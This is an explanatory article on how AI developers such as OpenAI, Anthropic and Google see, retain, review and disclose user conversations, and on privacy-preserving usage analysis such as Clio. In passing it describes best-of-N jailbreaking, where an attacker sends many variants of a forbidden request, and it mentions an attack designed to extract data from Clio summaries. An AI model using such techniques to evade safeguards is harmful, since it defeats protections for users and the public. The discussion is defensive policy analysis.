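# How developers of general-purpose AI models can learn how their models are used without surveilling users

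## Who knows what about how a model is used

A general-purpose AI model is a program trained on a very large and varied body of material, so it can write, translate, answer questions, produce computer code and operate other software. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google train these models and offer them to the public through their own chat apps. A business can also rent a model and build it into a product, whose users may never deal with the company that trained the model. To find misuse and faults, that company needs to know what people do with the model, but other organisations hold much of that information.

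The developer is the company that trains the model. A deployer uses the model in its own work or in a product for others, and the user is the person who types to the finished system or gives it tasks. Deployers often get access to the model through a cloud company, which resells it from its own data centres.

Take an invented hospital that rents a model and builds a scheduling assistant on it. The hospital writes standing instructions for the assistant, connects it to the appointment calendar and puts it on its website. A patient writes that she has to move Thursday's scan because her chemotherapy now starts on Wednesday. The hospital's software bundles the instructions, her message and the free slots from the calendar into one request, sends the request to the model and shows her the reply. The three parties come away with very different knowledge:

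| | Patient | Hospital | Developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her conversation | Yes | Yes | Depends on how the hospital rents the model |
| The instructions and connected software | No | Yes | Only what travels inside the request |
| Who she is | Yes | Yes | Only if the request gives it away |
| Whether she had the scan in time | Yes | Yes | No |
| How the assistant treats other patients | No | Yes | Depends on how the hospital rents the model |
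| How the model behaves in other organisations | No | No | In part |

Most of what the hospital knows here is deployment context: who uses the model, for what purpose, in what setting, with what tools and with what result. The developer gets only fragments of this. Its one advantage, shown in the last row, is that it can compare this assistant with thousands of others that run on the same model, which neither the patient nor the hospital can do.

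### Content and metadata

The data that reaches a developer is either content, meaning prompts and responses, or metadata, such as which account sent a request, when, and how much it used. OpenAI makes this distinction in the documentation for its application programming interface (API), which customers' software uses to send requests to a model. The documentation defines "system data" as account details, usage statistics, billing information and similar data that contain no customer content.

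The distinction is less clear in practice than in the definition. OpenAI counts the output schema, the list of fields that a customer wants the model to fill in, as system data. But a schema with fields for "ward", "procedure" and "urgency" reveals a good deal about what the hospital is doing, even if it contains no patient information. Anthropic's *API and data retention* tells health customers to keep patient information out of schemas, because the company stores schemas separately from messages and without the same protections. Classifiers, which are programs that label text, for example as likely misuse, make the distinction even less clear because their labels can outlast the text. If a patient tells the assistant that she cannot go on without an earlier appointment, a classifier might record a self-harm flag. Anyone who later sees only the flag cannot tell whether she was in distress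 or asking for something dangerous.

A company that hosts a model must process each request in full on its machines to answer it. The access routes differ in whether the text is stored afterwards, who holds it, and who may read it.

### From the chat app to the downloaded model

A developer can see the most about how its model is used in its own chat app, where there is no deployer between it and the user. According to OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*, ordinary chats stay in the account until the user deletes them or, in a company workspace, until the workspace's policy removes them. OpenAI then schedules them for permanent deletion within 30 days, unless it has already unlinked them from the account or must keep them for security or legal reasons. It may also keep temporary chats for up to 30 days. The legal exception has mattered in practice, as OpenAI has had to explain to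 users how a court order on data retention affects them.

Anthropic also deletes a chat from its storage within 30 days after the user deletes it. But Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* lists much longer periods for some chats: up to five years, in de-identified form, for those the user has allowed it to train on, and up to two years for those its systems flag as breaking its rules. It keeps the classifier scores of flagged chats for up to seven years, so it can keep this metadata five years longer than the chats themselves.

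Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* says that Google deletes activity in its Gemini app after 18 months by default, though users can choose another period. Google keeps chats that human reviewers have read for up to three years, even if the user deletes them. When the activity setting is off, it still keeps new chats for 72 hours. According to the notice, the app can also collect metadata such as device identifiers, general location, interaction logs and crash reports. On phones, where permissions allow, it can collect call and message logs and the list of installed apps.

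When employees use personal chat accounts for work, the developer can know more about that use than the employer does, which is the reverse of the usual situation. If a hospital clerk pastes tomorrow's appointment list into a personal account, for example, the developer holds the full text and the hospital doesn't know it was shared.

Through the API, the developer receives whatever the hospital's software sends. By default, OpenAI logs API use to monitor for abuse and keeps the logs for up to 30 days, or longer where the law or the prevention of harm requires it. The logs may contain prompts, responses and classifier outputs. OpenAI separately stores whatever a feature needs to work, and for some features, such as saved conversations, it keeps that data until the customer deletes it. For its equivalent service, Google keeps prompts, the context sent with them and the outputs for 55 days,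 according to its *Abuse monitoring*, and authorised employees may read what its filters flag.

Anthropic's published terms for the API do not quite agree on how long it keeps data. In *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic commits to deleting inputs and outputs within 30 days. In its technical documentation, it writes that it does not retain conversation content by default, except for "Covered Models", its most capable ones, which require 30-day retention. Both can be true if 30 days is only an outer limit, but a hospital would have to ask Anthropic what happens to its patients' messages.

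A 30-day log of the scheduling assistant would show the developer the hospital's instructions, the patient's message and the free slots. It would not show what happened on Wednesday, or who the patient is unless the text identifies her. Deployers can choose to send more. OpenAI invites them to attach a "safety identifier" to requests, a stable marker that lets both sides trace abuse to one end user without cutting off the whole organisation. Anthropic lets a platform register the people or companies it serves, with an optional name and up to 16 free-form fields. Both options can give the developer some context about the deployment, but only a limited amount, and only if the deployer fills them in.

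When a cloud company resells a model, the developer usually cannot see customers' prompts and outputs. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models in its own data centres and states that this content is not available to OpenAI. If Microsoft's monitoring finds signs of abuse, it may select a sample for review, by AI models first and by Microsoft employees where necessary. Amazon's cloud arm, AWS, rents out models through a service called Bedrock. According to AWS's *Data retention*, AWS does not share content with model developers, and most models on Bedrock need no human review. Anthropic's Claude Fable models are an exception because Anthropic requires review as a condition of access. AWS keeps their prompts and outputs for up to 30 days and may review them, but does not send them to Anthropic.

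That arrangement is recent. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that when Claude Fable 5 launched in June 2026, customers could use it on Bedrock only if they agreed to send prompts and outputs to Anthropic. AWS now describes that setting as a legacy one that shares nothing. Google's cloud seems closer to the earlier arrangement. For models it classes as "Advanced AI", Google logs all prompts and responses for up to 30 days, and it tells customers that they must enable sharing with Anthropic to use Fable 5. Yet Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* says that retained data from Google's platform stays in Google's cloud. Anthropic's tools may analyse the logs there, since Google mentions that model providers run automated checks on logged data, but neither company says so explicitly.

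The cloud company that bills a customer is not always the one that handles its data. Anthropic handles the data on "Claude Platform on AWS", while Amazon handles it on Bedrock. A hospital buying the same model through AWS could therefore have its patients' information held by either company, depending on which service it used.

Under zero data retention (ZDR), a business customer gets a contractual promise that the developer will not keep prompts and responses after processing them. Customers need the developer's approval for it. What remains is mostly metadata: Anthropic still keeps the results of its safety classifiers, for instance. The exceptions are wide enough to matter:

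- Anthropic may keep flagged inputs and outputs for up to two years, whatever the contract.
- OpenAI keeps images that its scanner marks as possible child sexual abuse material, for manual review.
- Some features fall outside the promise altogether. Anthropic holds batches of requests for 29 days and uploaded files until they expire or the customer deletes them.

OpenAI also makes customers with ZDR responsible for their users' compliance with its policies, so part of the monitoring falls to the customer, who can still see the text. In 2026 Anthropic withdrew ordinary ZDR from its strongest models and, in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, proposed keeping the monitoring records in storage that the customer controls.

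Hospitals in the United States can use Anthropic's models without zero data retention (ZDR), even though patient data is sensitive. They handle this data under HIPAA, a health privacy law, and Anthropic offers them a separate arrangement that lets it retain data if encryption, access controls and audit logs protect it. Anthropic tells these customers that they do not also need ZDR. The sensitivity of data is therefore a poor guide to how much of it the developer holds.

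Developers can see the least about how a model is used when anyone can download its weights, the numbers that training produces. If the hospital runs such a model on its own servers, the developer receives no requests and, by default, no metadata, so it depends on what people choose to tell it. A cloud company may also treat these models differently. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* provides for storing flagged traffic to OpenAI's models for up to 30 days, but exempts the open-weight ones.

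### What tests before release cannot find

Developers need to know how their models are used because testing before release can miss important risks. They test heavily, with standard question sets and with red-teaming, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. But *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024), which describes a system Anthropic built to summarise conversations in bulk, notes that such tests "can only test for issues we think to look for".

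One example is a network of automated accounts that used the free version of Claude to write spam for search engines. A request for a web article about garden furniture is harmless, and a test of the model's answer would find nothing wrong. The abuse was the coordination between accounts, which was not visible in any single conversation. Anthropic found the network by looking across many conversations, and banned it.

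Attacks on the model's safeguards can also be spread across many requests. Anthropic describes "best-of-N jailbreaking", in which an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request, hoping one gets through. Testers can try the technique in advance, but developers need records of use to learn whether someone is using it now and what they are targeting. Anthropic says that state-sponsored espionage and data extortion also become visible only across many requests. That claim deserves some caution, because Anthropic gives no figures and wrote the passage to justify keeping customers' data. The spam network is firmer evidence, because Anthropic acted on it.

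Other risks come from the setting and need no bad intent. Suppose the hospital's assistant always offers the earliest free slot, and the calendar does not mark which scans require an empty stomach. Patients with afternoon appointments arrive having eaten lunch, and staff send them home. No developer could have tested for this without the hospital's calendar and rules. The hospital's record of cancelled scans would reveal the fault, but a full transcript would not, because every reply in it is polite and accurate.

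Deployments of this sort have the least published evidence about real use. Tamkin and colleagues drew their usage results from a million conversations in Claude's consumer app and excluded all business and API customers. This is understandable on privacy grounds, but it means the best-known study of how people use Claude covers the route on which Anthropic could already see the most.

The hospital can rewrite its instructions, fix its calendar or switch the assistant off, but it cannot retrain the model. If the developer did so, the correction would reach every deployer at once, though the developer often knows the least about what needs correcting. Tamkin and colleagues list reasons for the developer not to keep and read everyone's conversations: people confide sensitive personal and business matters to these systems, some of the material would distress the reviewers, and users send millions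 of messages a day, far more than any staff could read. Even if the developer read every word from the scheduling assistant, it would not know whether the patient had her scan before Wednesday. The hospital would have to report that, as the law requires in some cases.

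## What makes learning about use into surveillance

People who object to a company studying their conversations usually call it surveillance. The word covers at least seven things that a company can do with a message, and the company can do some of them without the others. For the patient who told the hospital's assistant about her chemotherapy, they would look like this:

| Act | What happens to her message |
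|---|---|
| Collecting | It reaches the developer's machines, because the model cannot answer it otherwise |
| Retaining | The developer still has it next week |
| Scanning by machine | A classifier checks it for signs of misuse or distress |
| Human review | An employee or contractor reads it |
| Linking | Someone connects it to her name, account or phone |
| Reuse | The developer trains a new model on it, or uses it to choose adverts |
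| Disclosure | An advertising firm, a court or the police get a copy |

Apart from collecting, these acts are mostly a matter of choice, at least until a court or a law intervenes.

Disclosure, for example, can happen without human review. For *Tracking Conversations*, Jazlan, Vekaria and colleagues (2026) typed "pregnancy test near me" into 20 chatbots and recorded where their web pages sent data. Seventeen sent data to at least one outside company, for reasons unrelated to safety. Three of the smaller services sent readable pieces of the question and the answer to Microsoft Clarity, a tool that lets website owners replay a visitor's session. Fifteen passed on the chat's web address or identifier, which contains none of the conversation but lets the recipient link other information to the chat. The researchers used one prompt and a browser without tracking protection, so other users' chats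 may be shared less, and the chatbots' private modes reduced the sharing a good deal.

### Two accounts of what is wrong

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum developed the idea of contextual integrity, most fully in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it stays secret. She describes a flow by five things: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and the terms on which it passes, such as in confidence or under a legal order. Changing any one of them can make a flow wrong. A patient expects the hospital to pass her chemotherapy date to the radiology department, but the hospital would wrong her if it passed the same date to her employer.

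Chatbots are a difficult case for this account because their norms are not settled. Someone who describes three weeks of headaches to a chatbot may be treating it as a doctor, a search engine or a diary, each of which has different rules. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compares the policies and screens of five chatbots and argues that people use them in place of protected relationships, though nothing like professional secrecy applies. The survey evidence is thin. *New study maps the privacy gap in consumer AI*, also by Christakis, cites a 2024 survey of over 2,000 American adults, 45% of whom thought chatbot companies should never store health information. A British study found that 76% of chatbot users lacked a basic understanding of the privacy risks. Norms are hard to derive from the expectations of people who do not know what happens to their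 data. Where a practice is new, Nissenbaum asks whether the flow of information serves the purposes of the setting and the interests of the people in it, which leaves a lot to judgement.

European data-protection law starts from the company's purpose. Under the purpose limitation rule in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company must collect personal data for specified, explicit and legitimate purposes, and may not later process it in ways incompatible with them. The minimisation rule requires the data to be adequate, relevant and limited to what the purpose requires. A related rule limits how long the company may keep the data in a form that identifies people.

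The GDPR also assigns responsibility. The controller decides why and how to process the data, and a processor handles it on the controller's behalf, following its instructions. In its own chat app, the developer is the controller. In the hospital's case, the hospital is normally the controller and the developer a processor. But if the developer starts studying the hospital's messages to find new kinds of misuse across all its customers, it is choosing a purpose of its own. For that work it takes on a controller's duties, including the need for a legal basis. If it does so against the hospital's instructions, it also breaks the regulation. So European law tends to give developers the least freedom to examine the deployments they know least about.

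Purpose limitation and contextual integrity can lead to different conclusions. A company may try to satisfy purpose limitation with a broad phrase in its privacy policy, such as "improving our services", that hardly any user has read. Under contextual integrity, that phrase would carry little weight. Christakis found at least two providers that treat a single thumbs-up or thumbs-down as permission to train on the whole conversation, even if the user had opted out of training. In February 2026 OpenAI began testing adverts in ChatGPT that can draw on past chats if the user has the memory feature on. Christakis recommends that companies separate safety, analytics and training in their settings, which would give purpose limitation some force in practice. Regulators can also fine a company for breaking the GDPR, but not for breaching contextual integrity.

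Another worry is that people who believe someone is watching may stop asking legitimate questions, which is known as a chilling effect. The best-known evidence comes from outside AI. In *Chilling Effects*, Jonathon Penney (2016) studied traffic to 48 Wikipedia articles on subjects related to terrorism around June 2013, when newspapers began to publish Edward Snowden's documents on US government surveillance. Views fell immediately, and the longer-term trend changed too. For chatbots, Christakis asserts that uncertainty makes some users censor themselves and others disclose too much, but the surveys he cites mostly show people disclosing too much. In one, 62% of people who used generative AI were willing to discuss personal medical topics with a chatbot. Some people probably do hold back, but nobody has a good estimate of how many.

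### Scans that no human sees

An email spam filter scans every message, and few people feel that it spies on them. One could defend a developer's classifiers in the same way, by arguing that nobody loses privacy if no person learns anything. The GDPR still applies to these scans, because its definition of processing includes automated processing, but that doesn't settle whether they are objectionable.

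The possible consequences of a scan seem a better test of whether it is surveillance. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how classifiers, reasoning models, blocklists and other tools analyse what users write and how they behave. Trained staff then assess flagged accounts, looking at the surrounding conversation and patterns over time. They can dismiss the flag, ban the user or escalate the case, and OpenAI notifies the police if it finds an imminent and credible risk to others.

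A scan of this kind can't remain purely automatic, because of simple arithmetic. Suppose that 100 of ChatGPT's more than 900 million users are planning an attack, and that a classifier catches all of them while wrongly flagging only one innocent user in 100,000. That would be an extraordinarily good classifier. It would still produce about 9,000 false alarms alongside the 100 real ones, so almost 99% of the people it flagged would be innocent. The company must either act on flags that are nearly always wrong or have people read the conversations. (These error rates are invented. OpenAI has not published its own.)

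A scan that can pick out one person for a ban or a police visit is surveillance in the ordinary sense, even though no human reads most of what it covers. The word fits much less well when a scan produces only a count or a topic, as with machine-written summaries of many conversations, provided nobody can trace the result back to a person.

### Contractors and Project Lily

Removing names is the usual way to make human review acceptable. Drawing on a September 2026 leak, Cox (2026) reported in *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, for the news site 404 Media, that OpenAI was hiring hundreds of contractors to read real ChatGPT conversations, sometimes whole ones, and rate the replies. The ratings were meant to improve the model, for instance by making it flatter users less. The contractors did not see usernames, and OpenAI said it tried to remove personal information first but acknowledged that sensitive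 details could get through.

According to *Hundreds of contractors are reportedly reading real ChatGPT conversations* (Constantin, 2026), reviewers could also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembered about the user, which sometimes showed what the person had used the chatbot for before and roughly where they might live. OpenAI warns on its page for the filtering model that the model can miss uncommon identifiers and remove too little when it has little context. If the patient had written to ChatGPT, the filter could have deleted her name and left the chemotherapy, the day of the scan and the town. Those details would not identify her to a stranger, but a reviewer who happened to be her neighbour might recognise her.

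By Nissenbaum's standard, both the recipient and the terms have changed. The user wrote to get an answer, and a contractor read the exchange to grade it. Under the GDPR, OpenAI may use outside reviewers as processors if a contract binds them. Whether it told users is a harder question. Constantin points to *EDPS v SRB*, a September 2025 ruling in which the EU's Court of Justice held that the duty to inform people applies when the controller collects the data, whether or not the eventual recipient can identify anyone. The case involved an EU body that had passed coded comments to a consultancy, and it fell under a parallel regulation for EU institutions, but the reasoning applies well to the GDPR. OpenAI therefore cannot use the missing usernames to excuse a lack of notice, though the ruling doesn't settle whether the notice it gave was good enough. When 404 Media asked where OpenAI tells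 users that people may read their chats, the company did not answer, and after publication it pointed to a help page.

Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review to improve its models, for users who have switched the setting on, and said that it removes account identifiers first. Of the five chatbots that Christakis compared, only Google's Gemini warned users on screen not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

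The Project Lily reports show that it matters who reads a conversation and why, not only whether a person reads it. A user could reasonably accept a trained investigator reading a flagged threat and still object to a contractor grading an ordinary conversation about a divorce. The reports are not evidence against safety review itself, because the Project Lily reviewers were not looking for misuse.

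### Logs that a court wants

Even a company that uses data only for its stated purposes does not fully control what happens to that data. The New York Times sued OpenAI in 2023, alleging that OpenAI had trained its models on the newspaper's work without permission. In May 2025 a judge ordered OpenAI to keep its chat logs, including those it would otherwise have deleted, so that the newspaper could look for evidence. The order overrode OpenAI's promise to erase deleted chats within 30 days. Engadget's *OpenAI no longer has to preserve all of its ChatGPT data* reported that OpenAI appealed, calling the order an "overreach" that put users' privacy at risk.

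OpenAI's duty to keep new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York's *Stipulation and Order to Terminate OpenAI’s Ongoing Obligations Under the Preservation Order* (2025) required the company to keep the data it had already set aside. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025), The New York Times was still demanding that OpenAI keep certain user data from April to September of that year. A chat that someone deleted in June 2025 could therefore still be stored months later because of a lawsuit they had no part in.

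The court also ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations that predated the preservation order. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025) described them as a random sample from December 2022 to November 2024. The sample excluded business and API customers. OpenAI kept tens of billions of logs in the ordinary course of business, according to Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When Chats Become Evidence* (2026). On 5 January 2026 a district judge upheld the decision, finding that the lower judge had "adequately balanced" users' privacy against the relevance of the chats, according to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026). Two months later the court ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs, as Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP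 Suit* (2026) reported.

Government requests are few by comparison, though their number is growing. In the second half of 2025, OpenAI received 75 requests for the content of conversations and disclosed data in 62 of them, covering 84 accounts. It received 146 such requests in the first half of 2026, according to OpenAI's *Trust & transparency*.

OpenAI is hard to blame for the court's orders, since it fought them, but they show why minimisation matters even if one trusts the company completely. Anything a developer stores for safety is also available to people with other aims. Removing names reduces this risk but does not eliminate it, because the text of a conversation can identify its writer. A policy of deleting data promptly does not fully protect users either, since the 2025 order required OpenAI to start keeping data it had meant to delete.

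### When to call the police

The hardest decisions concern a single identified user. On 10 February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, most of them at a secondary school. OpenAI's automated system had detected the killer's account in June 2025, according to a letter to the Canadian government from the company's vice-president of global policy (O'Leary, 2026). Staff reviewed the account and banned it for breaking OpenAI's rules, but they found no "credible and imminent planning" and did not tell the police. Owen and Hayes (2026), in *Scoping AI Chatbots into a revised Online Harms Act*, add that the system had flagged the conversations several times and that employees had debated whether to refer the case to the police.

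By the time of the letter, OpenAI had loosened its criteria so staff could refer a user who had not specified a target, a method and a time. O'Leary wrote that the company would have reported the account under the new criteria. She also disclosed that the killer had opened a second account, which OpenAI found only after the name became public. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, later said he was "deeply sorry" that the company had not alerted the police, according to the German broadcaster DW.

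Referrals to law enforcement now seem to be routine. OpenAI made more than 200 in the third quarter of 2026, but did not publish how many led to charges, which countries they went to, or how many it had made before (Rijo, 2026, *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*). OpenAI cites as a success the case of a Brazilian farmer who, over about two months, allegedly talked to ChatGPT about killing his eight-year-old son and attacking police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. The man spent 54 days in custody and was released with an electronic tag and a ban on approaching his son. Demirel (2026), in *ChatGPT konuşmaları FBI’ı harekete geçirdi*, attributes his release to delays in the investigation. His lawyer denies the accusations and argues that OpenAI handed over only his messages, without ChatGPT's replies. If so, investigators lacked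 half of the context that OpenAI considers essential when its own staff judge a conversation.

Other cases have ended very differently. In Florida, police arrested a man after OpenAI reported that he had told ChatGPT he would kill his former girlfriend by the end of the month. He had also recorded places she often went. He received eight years' probation, according to The Asia Business Daily's *US Man Who Told ChatGPT "I'll Kill My Ex-Girlfriend" Arrested*. In Strasbourg, police arrested a man who had asked ChatGPT how to get a gun to kill an intelligence agent. They found no weapon, and prosecutors dropped the case because he had only asked an AI questions, according to a summary by the aggregator Particle News. He had a psychiatric history and was hospitalized against his will after leaving custody. The summary says the alert came from the FBI but does not say whether OpenAI had reported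 him.

People who favour monitoring can argue from these cases that sometimes only the developer could prevent a killing. In The Star's *When chatbots are used to plan violence* (2026), a former OpenAI employee said that a search for "how to bomb" is cryptic, whereas a long chat contains much more evidence of intent. He acknowledged that novelists, people indulging in fantasy and researchers testing the system all cause false alarms, but he wants the law to require chatbot companies to report suspicious activity, as banks do for transactions possibly linked to crime. Even the most confidential professions have an exception for threats. In 1976 California's supreme court held in *Tarasoff* that therapists may have a duty to protect a person whom a patient threatens. By that precedent, contextual integrity could support a referral.

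This is a good argument for a narrow kind of monitoring, in which a company looks for imminent violence, has trained people judge the few serious cases, and reports those that meet a high threshold. It doesn't support keeping everyone's chats for years or grading them to improve a product. Reporting users the way banks report customers would also go well beyond it. American banks file millions of suspicious activity reports a year, partly because failing to report can cost them far more than reporting too much. Chatbot companies under the same pressure would send the police a great many reports about people who were only writing fiction or in a bad mood.

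Tumbler Ridge is weaker evidence for more scanning than it first appears. OpenAI had already scanned the conversations, read them and banned the account, and the failure was in deciding whether to refer the case to the police. The second account is the exception, and an uncomfortable one, because finding it sooner would have required OpenAI to link accounts to people more closely.

Outsiders also cannot yet judge the decision for themselves. British Columbia has sued OpenAI in California, and its attorney general said the company had refused to share the killer's chat history with the province (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history*, 2026). OpenAI is also challenging an order from the province's privacy commissioner to produce documents (The Canadian Press, *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order*, 2026). The lawsuit relies on a duty to warn that no court has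 applied to an AI company (Sharma, *B.C. sues OpenAI*, 2026). OpenAI has promised a public safety report every six months from early 2027 but has not committed to any particular figures (Rijo).

### Questions to ask of any method

Any method of learning about use, however private its designers consider it, should have an answer to these questions:

- Who sees the text? The answer should cover contractors as well as employees, and what happens after a machine flags something.
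- How long does anyone keep it? Flags, scores and summaries count too, and so does the possibility that a court extends the period.
- Can anyone link it to a person, either through an account or through details in the text itself?
- What else may the holder use it for, and would the user or the business customer find out if that changed?
- Who can check the answers? A regulator with access to records, or a design that makes a forbidden use technically impossible, is worth more than a sentence in a privacy policy.

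## Machine-written summaries of many conversations

Anthropic built Clio, which it described in December 2024, to learn what people do with Claude without staff reading their chats. Claude summarises each conversation in a sample, a program groups similar summaries, and Claude writes a description of each group. Analysts see only the descriptions and the size of each group. In OpenAI's studies of ChatGPT, researchers also don't see the messages, but a model sorts them into categories that the company chose beforehand. Most public knowledge of how people use chatbots comes from these two companies' reports, so errors in either method can mislead people outside the company too.

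### One conversation, step by step

The 2024 study covered only Claude's consumer app, so the hospital's scheduling assistant would not have appeared in it. Suppose instead that the patient opens the consumer app at home. She writes that her chemotherapy at St Brigid's starts on Wednesday and that the radiology desk has booked her scan for the same morning. She asks for a polite email requesting to move the scan to Tuesday. She then asks for a shorter version, and in her last message she says that she is terrified of Wednesday.

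Clio starts from a random sample, which Tamkin and colleagues drew in two ways. One picks conversations directly, so each has the same chance of selection. The other picks individual replies by Claude and keeps one per conversation, so a chat with forty replies is much more likely to enter the sample than the patient's, which has three. Analysts can also narrow the sample with a yes-or-no question that Claude answers about every chat. Before the 2024 US elections, they used such a question to select conversations about politics.

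Clio then extracts "facets", or attributes of a conversation. Ordinary code counts the messages. Claude 3 Haiku, a small and cheap model, identifies the language and states what the user wanted. For open-ended questions like the user's request, Anthropic instructs the model to write at most two sentences and to leave out phone numbers and all proper nouns, including names and places. Anthropic also supplies the start of the answer, "The user's overall request for the assistant is to". For the patient, the model might complete it with "draft a short email asking a hospital to move a scan that clashes with the start of chemotherapy."

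The summary omits the hospital's name but keeps the illness, because the instructions rule out identifying details but not sensitive ones. It also omits her fear, because the question was only about her request.

An embedding model turns the summary into a list of 768 numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with 768 dimensions. Summaries with similar meanings get nearby points. The patient's point would be close to that of a request to change a dental appointment and far from that of a request to fix payroll software. Clio groups the points into clusters with a standard method called k-means. Someone chooses the number of clusters, k, and the program places k centres among the points. It assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats both steps until the clusters stop changing. Every conversation ends up in exactly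 one cluster, even if it fits badly. Anthropic keeps k secret because a spammer who knew it could estimate how much coordinated activity would escape notice.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a stronger model, names the clusters. For each one, it receives 50 random summaries from the cluster and the 50 nearest summaries outside it, to show what sets the group apart. It then writes a two-sentence description and a name of up to ten words. The patient's cluster might be named "Write messages to reschedule medical appointments". The description and name would probably leave out the chemotherapy, since few of the other summaries would mention it.

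Clio discards clusters that contain too few conversations or too few separate accounts. It needs both minimums because one person who asked the same thing two hundred times could produce a cluster with enough conversations. Tamkin and colleagues don't publish the minimums. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), which describes an attack on Clio, gives a cluster of fewer than 50 chats as an example of one that Clio would remove.

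In the last privacy check, Claude rates each cluster's name and description from 1, for text that could identify a person or small group, to 5, for text with no identifying details. Clio removes the clusters that fail. The rating doesn't depend on how sensitive the subject is. For example, the instructions give a 5 to a sample about a user's severe suicidal thoughts.

A large run produces thousands of clusters, so Claude also arranges them in a hierarchy. The full list may not fit into one prompt, so Clio splits it into neighbourhoods of about 40 clusters and has Claude propose broader categories for each. Claude then merges duplicate categories, assigns every cluster to a category and renames the categories to match their contents. Each level is smaller than the one below by the same ratio, so a single level between 1,000 clusters at the bottom and 10 at the top would have 100. The patient's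 chat might end up under "Draft correspondence with health services" and, above that, "Write and edit everyday messages".

An analyst would see those names on a map or in a tree, with the size of each cluster and a breakdown by language or length. In research runs, the analyst can't open the chats.

Anthropic also has a safety version of Clio, which omits the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy check. Its results "can be linked back to individual accounts", according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, though only a small number of authorised staff may see them. Investigations that start from these results can lead to bans. The privacy claims in the rest of this section apply only to the research version.

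### Anthropic's own tests

Tamkin and colleagues tested the stages separately and then the pipeline as a whole:

| What they measured | Ordinary conversations | Concerning conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries that people judged accurate | 93% | 98% |
| Cluster names that people judged accurate | 99% | 96% |
| Names of broader clusters that people judged accurate | 95% | 99% |
| Synthetic conversations that Clio put under the right topic | 94% | 84% |

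Reviewers compared 200 real chats with Claude's summaries of them. Half the chats were chosen at random, and Anthropic's safety tools had flagged the other half. With only 100 chats in each half, the difference between 93% and 98% accuracy could easily be chance. Most errors involved long chats on several topics, where the summary left out some requests. Reviewers also checked 5,904 cluster assignments and found that about 3% of the conversations in a cluster didn't clearly belong there.

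The researchers tested the whole pipeline on conversations whose topics they already knew. They chose 20 broad topics by hand, such as financial planning, and used Claude to generate narrower topics and then 19,476 conversations in 15 languages. Clio summarised and clustered the conversations, then assigned each cluster to one of the 20 topics. Accuracy ranged from 92.7% in Georgian to 95.4% in English, compared with 5% for random guessing.

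Accuracy was ten points lower on 19,488 conversations about 18 harmful topics, such as making illegal drugs. Tamkin and colleagues attribute this partly to overlap between the topics and partly to Claude's evasiveness about such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

The 94% measures how well Clio sorts conversations into topics more than how well it discovers topics, because the researchers gave it the correct list. When Clio generated its own top-level clusters, the researchers judged the results by eye, without a score. Most clusters were sensible, but many questions about geopolitics went into one called "explain complex topics and troubleshoot technology issues". Claude also wrote the test conversations, which are probably tidier than real ones. The hand-checked summaries are better evidence that Clio works on real chats, though the sample was small.

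To test privacy, the researchers applied the 1-to-5 rating at three stages. About 10% of raw conversations scored 1 or 2, the scores that count as containing private information, compared with about 1.5% of summaries. No cluster description scored 3 or below. The model that gave the ratings correctly rated 98% of 1,237 test descriptions, about half of which contained invented private details.

That last stage covered far fewer items than the first. Tamkin and colleagues give the sample as 5,000 conversations in one place and 25,000 in another. If each cluster held about 100 conversations, as they assume when estimating costs, the audit covered only 50 descriptions, or 250 with the larger sample. If 50 descriptions contain no leaks, the true leak rate could still be up to about 6%. Rating the wording also can't show what a determined attacker could extract, so *CLIOPATRA* and *CanaryBench*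 (2026) test summaries for leaks directly.

The researchers estimate that running Clio on 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, or about a twentieth of a cent per conversation. Summarising the individual conversations accounts for $45 of the total. The estimate assumes an average conversation length of 1,000 tokens, the word fragments that models process.

### What Anthropic has changed

Anthropic has renamed Clio "Anthropic Insights" and now uses it to produce the Economic Index, a regular series of reports on how people use Claude at work and elsewhere. The reports rely heavily on set questions with a limited choice of answers, which the system can count. For the January 2026 report, Anthropic asked Claude how complex the task in each sampled transcript was, how much autonomy the user gave Claude, whether Claude succeeded, and whether the task was for work, education or personal use.

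Earlier reports each used about a week of data. The March 2026 report, for instance, covered 5 to 12 February. For its June report, Anthropic sampled conversations every day, which let it track use by the hour. Tax questions were eight times as common on 14 April, just before the US filing deadline, as on an average day in May. Personal use rose from about 35% of chats on weekdays to just under 50% at weekends. A new classifier also sorted Claude's outputs into more than 30 types. Explanations were the most common, at 17% of conversations.

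The reports now include some business use. Anthropic's September 2025 report was the first in the series to cover API traffic, and the June 2026 report gives monthly results for it. The data cover only requests sent directly to Anthropic, so a hospital that uses Claude through Amazon's Bedrock wouldn't be included, while one that uses Anthropic's own API could be counted as a tiny part of a percentage.

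Work by AI agents is harder to summarise than chat. In the June report, a typical chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while a typical session in Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, took a single human prompt. A summary of such a session mostly describes what the model did, with little evidence of what the person wanted or thought of the result.

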